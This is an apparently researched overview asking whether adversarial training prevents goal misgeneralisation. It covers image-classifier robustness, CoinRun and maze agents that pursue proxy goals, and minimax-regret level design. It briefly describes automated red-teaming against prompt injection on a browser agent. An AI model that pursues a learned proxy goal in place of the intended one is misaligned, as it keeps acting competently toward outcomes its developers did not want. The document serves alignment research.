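# Does adversarial training scale to robustness against misgeneralisation under distribution shift?

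## What adversarial training does and what it would have to prevent

In adversarial training, developers search for inputs or situations where a learned system fails, then train the system on them. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) recounts how researchers first used the method on image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories, and later extended it to language models and to agents that learn by trial and error. The method appeals to people working on AI safety because nobody can list in advance every situation that a capable system will meet. Developers would like a search procedure to find the dangerous ones, and would like the results to improve as they scale up the search. Whether the results do improve depends largely on the aim, since training a system to resist a known kind of attack does not necessarily make it keep pursuing the intended goal when circumstances change.

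### The training loop

One round of adversarial training has four steps.

1. An adversary proposes a situation. The adversary may be a person, an algorithm or another model, and its task is to find a case that the system handles badly.
2. The system acts. It labels the picture, plays the level or answers the message.
3. A grader (a program, a model or a person) decides whether the behaviour was acceptable.
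4. A training algorithm adjusts the system so that the failure becomes less likely.

The adversary then starts again against the changed system. Failures that it never provokes will not appear in training. If the grader approves bad behaviour, training will reinforce it, so the method needs some source of correct answers.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this loop down as an optimisation problem for image classifiers. Ordinary training solves

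$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,L(\theta,x,y)\,\big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. An input $x$ is a picture, given as a list of pixel values, and $y$ is its correct label. The pairs $(x,y)$ come from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that distribution. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. So the formula tells the developer to choose the parameters that make the average loss as small as possible. Adversarial training solves instead

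$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

Here $\delta$ is a change to the input, and $\mathcal{S}$, the threat model, is the set of changes that the adversary may make. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, each pixel could change by at most a small fixed amount, so that a person would hardly notice. For each picture, the adversary picks the allowed change that raises the loss most (the inner $\max$). Training then picks parameters that keep the resulting loss low, still averaged over the pictures (the outer $\min$).

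Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated the solution with projected gradient descent. The algorithm starts from a random allowed change, computes which direction of pixel change raises the loss, takes a small step in that direction, moves the result back into $\mathcal{S}$ if it falls outside, and repeats. The network then trains on the altered image with its original label.

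A very small adversarial loss guarantees that no allowed change will fool the network, but training has to get the loss that small. Against the strongest attacks that Mądry and colleagues tested, their best network classified over 89% of handwritten digits correctly but only 46% of images from CIFAR10, a harder standard set. The search also has to find the worst change or come close to it. They ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around individual pictures and found the final losses tightly clustered, which is encouraging, though they grant that isolated and much worse changes could exist. Most important for generalisation, the guarantee covers only changes within $\mathcal{S}$. A photograph taken in fog differs from a clear one by far more than a small change to each pixel, so the guarantee does not cover it.

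### Distribution shift, and two ways to fail under it

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system encounters in training and those it encounters in use. *AI Alignment* treats attacks as one case of it, because an attacker may design inputs to make the system fail, while ordinary training inputs aren't designed to do that. On this view, adversarial training works by widening the training distribution. The added inputs may differ only slightly from the originals, as with small pixel changes, or they may be anything that fools the system, including inputs a generative model makes from scratch.

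Under distribution shift, a system may lose its capability and get stuck, act at random or break. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates a different failure in CoinRun, a simple platform video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places that the agent could reach, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it usually ignored the coin.

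The reward was correct, but in training "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same behaviour, so both earned the same reward. "Go right" is a proxy goal, an unintended goal that leads to nearly the same behaviour as the intended one in training. In a distinguishing situation, such as a level with the coin somewhere else, pursuing the proxy goal gives a worse result under the intended goal. The original training contained no such situations.

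Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test whether the agent had learned to seek the wall instead. In all 114 trials in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. CoinRun generates its levels by algorithm to give agents varied practice, but that variety had not prevented the misgeneralisation. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced it.

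They call the failure goal misgeneralisation: the agent stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Their formal definition compares two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what the agent saw and did. One is that an agent was pursuing some reward function, and the other is that a "device" was executing a fixed rule. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the test reward is low and yet, on average, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, where these are the probabilities of the trajectory under the agent and device explanations. In a grid world small enough for the calculation, a policy that walked to the goal's old location had a probability of 0.9999 of being an agent. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random when off it. They acknowledge that the calculation is intractable for large environments.

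*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralisation for any learning system. It occurs when, in the test setting, a model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal instead of the intended one. A model counts as capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or a short extra round of training, would make it do the task well. Behaviour is consistent with a goal if it achieves that goal well, whether or not the model represents a goal internally or wants anything. The definition excludes specification gaming, where the feedback is wrong and the system does what that feedback rewards.

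Shah and colleagues also describe an agent that failed without anyone designing it to. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a simulated 3D world, and in training it often had an expert bot to follow. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot too, even though it could observe the penalties it was receiving. It did far worse than a policy that moves at random. Goal misgeneralisation worries people more than a loss of capability does because a competent system can get much further in pursuing the wrong goal.

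### How good is the evidence?

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, judged the evidence for goal misgeneralisation weak. All the examples she found were demonstrations rather than cases from deployed systems, and some relied on crude differences between training and test. Observers had seen only behaviour, so they could not know what goal, if any, a system had learned. She also argued that in realistic settings a wrong goal will often show up as incompetence, and nobody would deploy an incompetent system.

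Her example for this last point is a classifier of skin lesions that took a ruler in the photograph as a sign of cancer. Shah and colleagues list the same classifier as a case of goal misgeneralisation, with "detect rulers" as the learned goal. The dispute depends on what "capable" means. By their definition, an experiment could settle it by testing whether a little tuning would make the classifier detect tumours.

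The objection about behaviour seems the least serious. People affected by a system's actions have little reason to care whether an inner goal produces them, and Hadshar allows that a sufficiently capable system which behaves this way would be functionally misaligned. The objection about realism is harder to answer. Shah and colleagues concede that they built many of their examples to show the failure, so the examples are little guide to how often it happens. The AI governance paper *Institutional AI* (2026) still presents CoinRun and similar demonstrations as the most direct empirical evidence that systems develop unintended goals.

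The evidence may be thin partly because researchers lack tools for detecting misgeneralisation. According to the review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), even a small gap between a language-model agent's intended and learned objectives can affect many later actions before anyone detects it. One proposed remedy is the process reward model, which scores the intermediate steps of a system's reasoning. The review finds that the evidence for it comes mainly from mathematics and does not show that it can detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task. The published record therefore does not settle whether realistic cases are rare or hard to recognise.

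### Finding failures and training on them

Red-teaming is often mentioned alongside adversarial training and shares most of its steps. A red team, human or automated, creates situations meant to make a system misbehave, then records and grades what the system does. Adversarial training also updates the system based on the results. *AI Alignment* gives red-teaming two purposes, to gain assurance about a finished system and to supply material for adversarial training.

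These purposes conflict slightly. Once developers have trained a model on a set of attacks, testing it on the same set shows only whether it learned to resist those attacks, not how robust it is in general. To learn more, they need a held-out test on attacks or situations they did not use in training, and preferably also a new adversary trained or adapted against the finished, defended system.

In industry the two activities have moved closer together. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes automated red-teaming that uses reinforcement learning to look for exploits against a browser agent, so that the company can patch them before attackers use them. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the system reads, such as a web page. Half a year later, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reported that existing red-teaming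 approaches "are not scalable" and had become a bottleneck, and that the company's latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests. OpenAI therefore trained a model to find failures.

### What can grow, and what "it scales" can mean

Developers can scale up at least four things: the strength of the adversary, the computation used for training, the size of the model, and the variety of situations.

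A stronger adversary searches longer or more cleverly within its threat model. Mądry and colleagues increased the number of attack steps from one to many and found that the loss the adversary achieved rose quickly and then levelled off, so further steps of the same kind added little in their setting. Training needs compute for this search as well as for the updates, since each round attacks the network before training on the result. In the same experiments, networks also needed significantly more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary images.

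The other three cannot replace variety. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) trains maze agents with an adversary that looks for levels where the agent falls far short of the best possible result. It explains that if every best way of pursuing the proxy goal in a level is also a best way of pursuing the intended goal, training in that level never penalises an agent that pursues the proxy goal perfectly. A million more CoinRun levels with the coin at the right-hand end would therefore give no signal against running right. A larger network might happen to prefer the coin, but the reward would not train it to do so.

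Shah and colleagues think the main difficulty with varied training is anticipating which kinds of variety will matter. Many features of the world stay fixed throughout training without anyone noticing. Their example is a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, whose user happens to always meet her friends in restaurants, so it learns to book restaurants.

When someone reports that adversarial training scales, they may therefore be making any of three claims.

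The most modest claim is that failures on the trained attacks fall as developers use more compute. Developers can test this by attacking the system in the ways it was trained against, perhaps with new examples of the same kind, and plotting the attack success rate (here, the share of attempts that produce the failure) against the compute used. Mądry and colleagues give evidence of this general kind, since stronger training attacks and larger networks made their classifiers harder to fool with small pixel changes. A falling curve shows growing resistance to a known attack, but by itself it isn't evidence about the system's goals.

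A more demanding claim is that defence keeps pace with an attacker who also uses more compute. Testing this requires a new adversary and a measure of both attack compute, used to find a failure, and defence compute, used for adversarial training, including its own search for failures. If a developer had to multiply defence compute by ten every time attackers doubled theirs, the attackers would pull ahead even if failures on the trained attacks fell every year. For one narrow case, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that an attacker who relies only on gradients, as projected gradient descent does, will not find significantly worse changes to an image than that method finds. If so, such an attacker gains little from more compute, as long as it stays within the same small pixel changes.

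For goal misgeneralisation, the most important claim is that the gains from adversarial training extend to shifts the adversary never produced. This claim can fail without an attacker, for example when a pandemic changes the system's circumstances. Testing it means putting the system into a kind of situation that training left out, and checking both whether it is still competent and whether it still pursues the intended goal.

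Even in toy games, the early evidence on this point is mixed. When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment and let the coin appear anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training, the agent then found coins anywhere in the level, including places where none had appeared in training. Langosco and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a mouse in a maze, where the cheese had always been in the top right corner. As they let the cheese appear in a larger region around that corner, performance improved, but the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. In both experiments the researchers already knew which feature the agent relied on and widened its range by hand, whereas an adversary would have to find that feature itself.

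## Maze agents: an adversary that chooses the training levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used an adversary to choose the training levels for simulated mice in computer-generated mazes. In most of the mazes, pursuing a proxy goal earned as much reward as pursuing the intended one. They tested whether the adversary would find the few levels that distinguished the two goals, and whether training on those levels would correct the mouse's goal. They evaluated the trained mice in mazes where the two goals lead to different places, with no adversary attacking them, so the results concern whether the goal generalises correctly rather than whether the mice resist a known attack.

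### Two theorems about rare levels

A level here is one complete maze, with its walls, the mouse's starting square and the objects in it. A policy $\pi$ is the rule by which the agent picks its actions. Its expected return $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ is the average total reward it earns in level $\theta$ under the intended goal $R$, with later rewards counting for slightly less. Regret is the gap between that return and the best return any policy could earn in the same level:

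$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

If the best policy would earn a reward of 0.9 in a maze and the mouse earns 0.2, the mouse's regret is 0.7. If walls block every path to the cheese, no policy can earn any reward, so regret is zero however the mouse behaves.

The researchers call a level non-distinguishing if every optimal policy for the proxy goal also earns the best possible return under the intended goal. A level is $C$-distinguishing if at least one optimal policy for the proxy goal falls more than $C$ short of that return. The definition requires only one such policy because a mouse heading for the corner may happen to cross the cheese on its way.

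In a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, $C$-distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of the training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of the deployment levels, and the rest are non-distinguishing. The worrying case is when $\alpha$ is close to zero and $\beta$ is close to one. Because training never finds the exact optimum, both theorems concern every policy whose score is within a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score.

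Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise its expected return over a fixed mix of training levels. The first theorem shows that this objective permits goal misgeneralisation whenever $\alpha\le\varepsilon$. In that case, some policy scores within $\varepsilon$ of the best in training, pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment, and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the intended goal there. To see why, suppose returns lie between 0 and 1. A policy that follows the proxy goal everywhere loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$.

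The second theorem concerns minimax expected regret, where an adversary may choose any mix of levels $\Lambda$:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\Lambda}\;G^R(\pi;\Lambda).$$

This formula has the same form as the one for image classifiers, but it uses regret instead of loss, and the adversary chooses mazes instead of changing pixels. Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return in deployment, for any $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The proof takes three steps.

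1. The deployment mix is one of the mixes that the adversary could have chosen, so regret in deployment cannot exceed regret on the adversary's worst mix.
2. An agent that sees the whole maze can act optimally in every maze, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero.
3. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore has a worst-case regret of at most $\varepsilon$, and its regret in deployment is no higher.

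Suppose that one training maze in a thousand distinguishes the goals ($\alpha=0.001$), that training stops within $\varepsilon=0.01$ of the optimum, and that every deployment maze distinguishes them ($\beta=1$). A mouse that pursues the proxy goal loses the whole reward of 1 in each distinguishing maze. Its average loss in training is only 0.001, a tenth of the tolerance, so ordinary training may well produce this mouse. Its average loss in deployment is 1. Under minimax regret, the adversary can put all the weight on distinguishing mazes, where the same mouse has a regret of 1, a hundred times the tolerance. Any mouse whose maximum regret is within the tolerance loses at most 0.01 in deployment.

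The first theorem shows that a misgeneralising policy can satisfy the training objective, not that training will find one. Which acceptable policy emerges depends on what the network learns most easily, which the theorem does not model. The second theorem assumes that the adversary always maximises regret. If its choice of levels can fall short of the maximum regret by as much as $\eta$, the cap on the loss rises to $\varepsilon+\eta$. With a tolerance of $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\eta=0.05$, the cap is 0.06. An adversary that never reaches a distinguishing maze can fall short by the full 1, and the cap then offers no protection.

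Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a converse. If a policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return under every possible mix of levels, it is an approximate minimax regret policy, whichever method produced it.

### Why the adversary looks for regret and not for failure

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea of training on high-regret levels. In unsupervised environment design, developers supply an environment with some settings left open, such as wall positions, and an algorithm chooses those settings to produce training levels. The paper's algorithm, PAIRED, trains three learners together: the agent that developers care about (the protagonist), a second agent (the antagonist) and an adversary that builds mazes.

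1. The adversary places the agent, the goal and then the obstacles, one at a time.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play the maze several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The adversary and the antagonist receive this difference as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

The adversary gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both agents fail in it. If the agents get more reward for solving a maze quickly, the adversary gets the most reward for the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. Once the protagonist has learned to solve such mazes, the adversary has to build harder ones. This produces a curriculum, in which the training situations change as the learner changes.

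An adversary rewarded for the protagonist's failures can simply wall off the goal. Dennis and colleagues compared the approaches in human-designed mazes that none of the agents had seen in training. In the Labyrinth maze, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained with an adversary rewarded for their failures and 0% for agents trained on random mazes. In a harder maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the others in none. The researchers did not test whether the agents had learned a proxy goal, so these results show only that navigation skill carried over to unfamiliar mazes.

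Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried the failure-seeking approach on goal misgeneralisation by having their adversaries select levels for low return instead of high regret. In their simplest maze game, unsolvable levels came to make up about 80% of the adversary's collection under most training mixes, compared with about 18% of ordinary generated levels. The agents then did badly even in ordinary mazes, probably because they hardly ever received a reward to learn from. Image classifiers don't have this problem because a slightly altered picture still has a correct label, so maximising the loss produces an example the network can learn from.

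### How the training methods choose levels

The main experiments compare an ordinary training method with methods that use one of two kinds of adversary. All the methods use the same network design and update the policy on the same amount of play.

Domain randomisation trains the agent without an adversary. For each batch, the program generates mazes from the fixed training mix, the agent plays them, and the algorithm updates the policy. Distinguishing levels therefore appear in the same proportion as in the mix.

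Robust prioritised level replay, or PLR⊥, keeps a store of 4,096 levels and alternates between two kinds of cycle.

1. In a search cycle, the program generates new mazes from the same fixed mix. The agent plays them, and the adversary estimates its regret in each and keeps the mazes with the highest estimates. The policy does not change.
2. In a training cycle, the adversary draws mazes from the store, favouring those with high regret. The agent plays them, the algorithm updates the policy, and the adversary revises its estimates.

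There are about two search cycles for each training cycle, and the agent doesn't learn from the mazes it plays during search. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021), which introduced the method, explains that this helps because updates on randomly generated levels can pull the policy towards doing well in ordinary levels at the expense of robustness. If the agent learns only from replayed levels, and if agent and adversary reach an equilibrium where neither can gain by changing its strategy alone, the agent ends up with a minimax regret policy.

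ACCEL (adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels) adds a third cycle. After each training cycle, it makes twelve small random changes to each maze just played, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting square. The agent plays the edited mazes, and those with high regret enter the store. PLR⊥ can only replay mazes that the generator produced, but ACCEL can turn one useful maze into many similar ones. In the main experiments, the edits could copy a distinguishing level but could not turn a non-distinguishing level into one.

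Both adversaries need an estimate of the best return a level allows. The "max-latest" estimator of regret takes the highest return the agent has achieved in that level and subtracts the current policy's average return there. It requires no knowledge of the game, but it underestimates regret in any level where the agent has never done well. The "oracle-latest" estimator replaces the agent's highest return with the true maximum, which a graph algorithm computes for each maze. The algorithm finds the shortest path in the cheese mazes and checks 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests in the third game. The oracle represents a better estimator than researchers currently have for realistic tasks.

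### What the mice learned

| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Ordinary training level | Distinguishing level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in that corner | Cheese elsewhere |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests, each of which uses up a key | Collect keys as well as opening chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

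The table is a slight simplification, since a few levels in the last column don't distinguish the goals (for example, when walls cut off the cheese). Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also tried none and all. They then tested the mice only on distinguishing levels.

With domain randomisation, the mice misgeneralised until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests. In Cheese on a Dish, 1% was enough. Mice that failed the test had not simply lost their ability to get around a maze, because they still did well in ordinary mazes and scored highly on the proxy goal, which the researchers measured but never rewarded.

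The regret-based methods usually needed far fewer distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them generalised correctly at 1%, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with the exact regret generalised correctly in all three games at every positive share tested, including one in 100,000. A run in either cheese game used 200 million steps of play for learning, in cycles of 256 parallel mazes and 128 steps each. If each parallel maze gets a fresh level in every search cycle, ACCEL generates roughly 1.6 million levels in a run. At a share of one in 100,000, only about 16 of those levels distinguish the goals, but ACCEL found some of them and multiplied them.

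The adversaries' choices fit this explanation. In nearly every setting, they played distinguishing levels more often than the generator produced them. But as the generator's share of these levels fell, the adversaries' share fell too, and every method with the ordinary edits failed once there were too few distinguishing levels or none. The second theorem has no such threshold because its adversary can choose any level directly.

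The clearest failure was in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with the max-latest estimator did worse than domain randomisation. Chests are scarce in this game's distinguishing levels, so a mouse rarely achieves a high return there by luck. Its best past return stays low, and so does the estimated regret, so the adversary passes over the levels most needed for training. The faulty estimates hurt ACCEL more than PLR⊥, apparently because ACCEL had more freedom to act on them.

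The researchers tested one mouse from each setting in Cheese in the Corner, placing the cheese on each of 122 squares of a single maze. Mice from the stronger methods found the cheese on more squares, but even they missed it on some, and a good average return would hide those failures.

Longer training with domain randomisation was a poor substitute for regret-based search. In Cheese on a Dish, the longest domain randomisation runs lasted 1,500 million steps, 7.5 times the usual length. When one level in a thousand was distinguishing, the mice gradually stopped misgeneralising after the usual 200 million steps. At lower shares the extra training helped less and less, and even the longest runs did not match what most regret-based methods had achieved within 200 million steps. A regret-based run of normal length took about 80 minutes on one graphics processor, twice as long as domain randomisation,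 because the mice also play mazes they do not learn from.

These thresholds, such as 10%, depend on how strongly the network is biased towards the proxy goal, which nobody can measure in advance in a realistic system. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers deliberately made the proxy goal easier to learn by giving the network six copies of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's. With one copy of each, even domain randomisation was fairly robust at small shares. The extra copies made it much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

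### What the adversary can reach, and what it needs to know

The theorem's protection covers only levels the adversary can choose. When the training mix contains no distinguishing levels, PLR⊥ has none to store, and ACCEL can get them only through its edits. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried several kinds of edit. In one version, the last edit moved the cheese to a random square or, in Keys and Chests, decided by a coin flip whether keys or chests would be scarce. The adversary then filled its store with distinguishing levels even at $\alpha=0$, with either regret estimator, and could prevent misgeneralisation. In another version, edits mostly returned mazes to the original training mix. This version did worse than the ordinary edits because the adversary could no longer reliably copy the rare levels it found.

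For the edits to work at $\alpha=0$, somebody had to decide that the cheese could move, but nobody had to know that the mouse was heading for the corner. This requires less of developers than guessing the proxy goal, but they can still fail to do it. In the example of the scheduling assistant that always books restaurants, no adversary working inside the simulator will produce a pandemic if the simulator's designers never thought of one.

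In the main tests, the deployment levels came from the same generator as the rare distinguishing levels in training, so the shift was in how common those levels were. In a further experiment, the researchers restricted the training generator to placing the cheese in a square region around the corner, then tested the mice with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Domain randomisation did badly for every size of region. The regret-based methods raised the share of training mazes with the cheese near the corner but not in it, and in some cases the mice also learned to find it in the rest of the maze. This is the study's best evidence that the gain can extend to levels the training generator could not produce, though it concerns only one feature of one game.

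The method also needs a correct reward in distinguishing levels. This is easy to provide in the maze, where a program can check whether the mouse has reached the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that in practice reward functions may be wrong in these rare cases. The adversary could then do harm by concentrating training on levels where the reward encourages the wrong behaviour. They leave methods for handling uncertainty about the goal in rare situations to future work.

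### Would a more capable adversary do better?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that minimax regret should suit more capable systems. Greater capability makes a wrong goal more dangerous, but more capable systems could also be stronger adversaries. They would be better at finding or constructing rare situations with high regret, which would give the agent a stronger training signal.

The experiments give this argument some support. The most flexible adversary with the exact regret was the most robust combination, and PLR⊥ with estimated regret was generally the weakest. But the argument does not account for an adversary that misjudges what is achievable in a level. In Keys and Chests, such misjudgments meant that greater freedom to construct levels made the outcome worse. None of these experiments used a learned adversary that grew more capable. The most robust combination's advantage came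 from a program that people had written to solve the mazes exactly, and no such program exists for most real tasks.

One proposal for better estimates is to train a separate policy to find the best return, much as PAIRED does with its antagonist. That could work, but the antagonist might acquire the same proxy goal as the agent. If both hoard keys, both will score badly in levels with few chests, and the small difference between their returns will make the estimated regret low even though the true regret is high. A more capable antagonist would help only if it gave a better estimate of the return achievable under the intended goal in unfamiliar situations, and a stronger version of the same learner won't necessarily do that.

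### Refinements of minimax regret

The proof that regret can fall to zero assumes that the agent sees the whole level, which it often can't. Suppose two levels look identical at the start but require opposite moves. No policy can do well in both, so some regret is unavoidable however long training lasts. An adversary that seeks high regret may then keep choosing such levels, although the agent can't improve on them any further. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, showed experimentally that learning stagnates in this way, even when the agent could still improve in other levels.

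This weakens the guarantee against goal misgeneralisation. The allowed loss becomes $\varepsilon+g$, where $g$ is the lowest achievable worst-case regret minus the unavoidable regret in deployment. If the agent's regret cannot fall below 0.3 in the hardest mix of levels but could reach zero in deployment, then $g=0.3$, and an agent pursuing a proxy goal could lose as much as $0.3+\varepsilon$ in deployment while still meeting the training objective. Beukman and colleagues propose a stricter objective that picks out a subset of the minimax regret policies, and an algorithm, ReMiDi, that continues to learn where ordinary regret-based training stops. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a refinement of this kind could close the gap, but they did not test one against goal misgeneralisation.

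*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) finds flaws in two common estimates of regret, one of which (MaxMC) closely resembles max-latest. It proposes averaging estimates made at every step of an episode, instead of estimating regret once at the start. This worked better both for adversaries that learn to generate levels and for methods that replay them. The experiments measured general performance, so they don't show whether the new estimator would make ACCEL succeed in Keys and Chests.

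A more basic objection concerns regret as a yardstick. As Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out, a measure of distance from the best possible outcome cannot distinguish a system that does less good than it might from one that does harm. They name Abdel Sadek and colleagues among those who measure performance this way. Their alternative uses two reference points. The baseline value $V^{\emptyset}$ is what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$ is the value of a world unrelated to human preferences, roughly one without the benefits of past human effort. Performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic (here $\eta$ is a degree of catastrophe between 0 and 1, not the adversary's error) if

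$$V\le \eta V^{\perp}+(1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}.$$

In the grid-world example, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is zero, so a performance of 3.9 or less is catastrophic to degree 0.5.

By this standard, the cheese mazes contain no catastrophes. A mouse that ignores the cheese scores zero, which is also the score for an empty maze. The experiments can show that regret-based training stops a mouse from missing an opportunity, but not that it would stop an agent from doing damage. The guarantee of 0.01 may also be too weak when the stakes are high, because it covers only the average outcome in each level. A policy with a 1% chance of total failure in every level would satisfy it.

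### Asking for help when no such level is available

If developers cannot reach any distinguishing level before deployment, no choice of training levels will help. For this case, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), where the agent's goal is left uncorrected but the agent asks an expert what to do in unfamiliar situations.

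The researchers trained one agent in ordinary CoinRun, where the coin is always at the far right, and ran it in levels where the coin could be elsewhere. A second agent, trained on such levels, served as the expert. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the expert chose its next action. The researchers tried five signals of uncertainty based on how the agent chose its actions, such as a low probability for its most likely action. They used ordinary play to set the thresholds for asking, for example so that the agent would ask in about 20% of steps. Each experiment covered 1,000 levels.

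Asking for help based on any of the signals worked better than getting no help, even when the agent asked only rarely. But the agent most often asked at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and seldom when it came upon a coin in the middle of the level. Asking at random moments worked significantly better, probably because some requests came early enough for the expert to lead the agent to the coin. A detector of unusual observations, applied to the network's internal representation of the scene, did only about as well as asking at random.

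Trinh and colleagues then tested whether better timing was possible. They trained a controller on the test levels to decide when the expert should act, which no developer could do before a real deployment. One version received the raw image, and the other received only the first agent's internal representation. Both did far better than every earlier method. The image version called the expert in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other version called the expert in 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it. It did so near ledges, where coins often lay, and apparently had no information about the coin itself.

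The likely explanation is that the first agent never learned to represent the coin, since it could earn the reward in training without noticing the coin. If so, the lack of distinguishing levels leaves the proxy goal in place and also deprives the agent of the information it needs to recognise that something has changed. An outside monitor with its own view of the scene might do better, but the one that Trinh and colleagues trained on ordinary CoinRun images barely beat the agent's own uncertainty signals.

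## Image classifiers: more compute, and shifts the training never covered

The adversaries in the maze experiments chose whole levels, including levels where the proxy goal and the intended goal led to different places. Adversaries for image classifiers usually have far less freedom, because they can only make slight changes to the pixels of a given picture. Researchers have measured closely how much extra compute improves resistance to such changes, but this is resistance to a known attack. Several groups have also tested the resulting networks on unaltered photographs, which does concern generalisation. What generalises in those tests is a rule for labelling pictures, and it takes some argument to extend the results to goals.

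### One picture in the training loop

CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as horse, cat and truck. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255. In the standard test, the adversary may raise or lower each value by at most 8. Papers write this limit as $\epsilon = 8/255$ because they rescale the values to run from 0 to 1. They call it an $\ell_\infty$ limit, meaning that it caps the change to each value, however many values change.

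Mądry and colleagues train against projected gradient descent. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, give the formula for one step of it, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$\delta^{t}=\mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal S}\Big(\delta^{t-1}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t-1}),y)\big)\Big).$$

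Here $f_\theta(x+\delta)$ is the network's output for the altered picture, and $\alpha$ is the step size, 2/255 in their experiments. The gradient $\nabla_\delta L$ shows whether raising each colour value would raise or lower the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every value moves by the full step whatever the size of its gradient. One colour value in the horse picture, originally 120, might go through the loop like this.

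1. The limit lets the value end up anywhere between 112 and 128.
2. The algorithm starts from a random allowed change, say +3, which puts the value at 123.
3. Raising the value would raise the loss, so the algorithm adds 2 and gets 125. All the other values in the picture move at the same time, each in its own direction.
4. Two more steps the same way would take the value to 129. The projection moves it back to 128, the nearest allowed value.
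5. The algorithm takes ten steps in all. If the gradient changes sign on the way, the value starts to fall again.
6. The network sees the altered picture with the label "horse", and the training algorithm updates the weights: $\theta \leftarrow \theta-\lambda\nabla_\theta L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{10}),y)$, where $\lambda$ is a small number that sets the size of the update.

In practice, each update averages over a batch of one or two thousand pictures. Each attack step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training round with ten attack steps takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary round. Like many recent record-holders, they train with a variant called TRADES. It adds the ordinary loss on the unaltered picture to a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs for the original and altered pictures. Developers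 can adjust the penalty's weight to trade accuracy against resistance.

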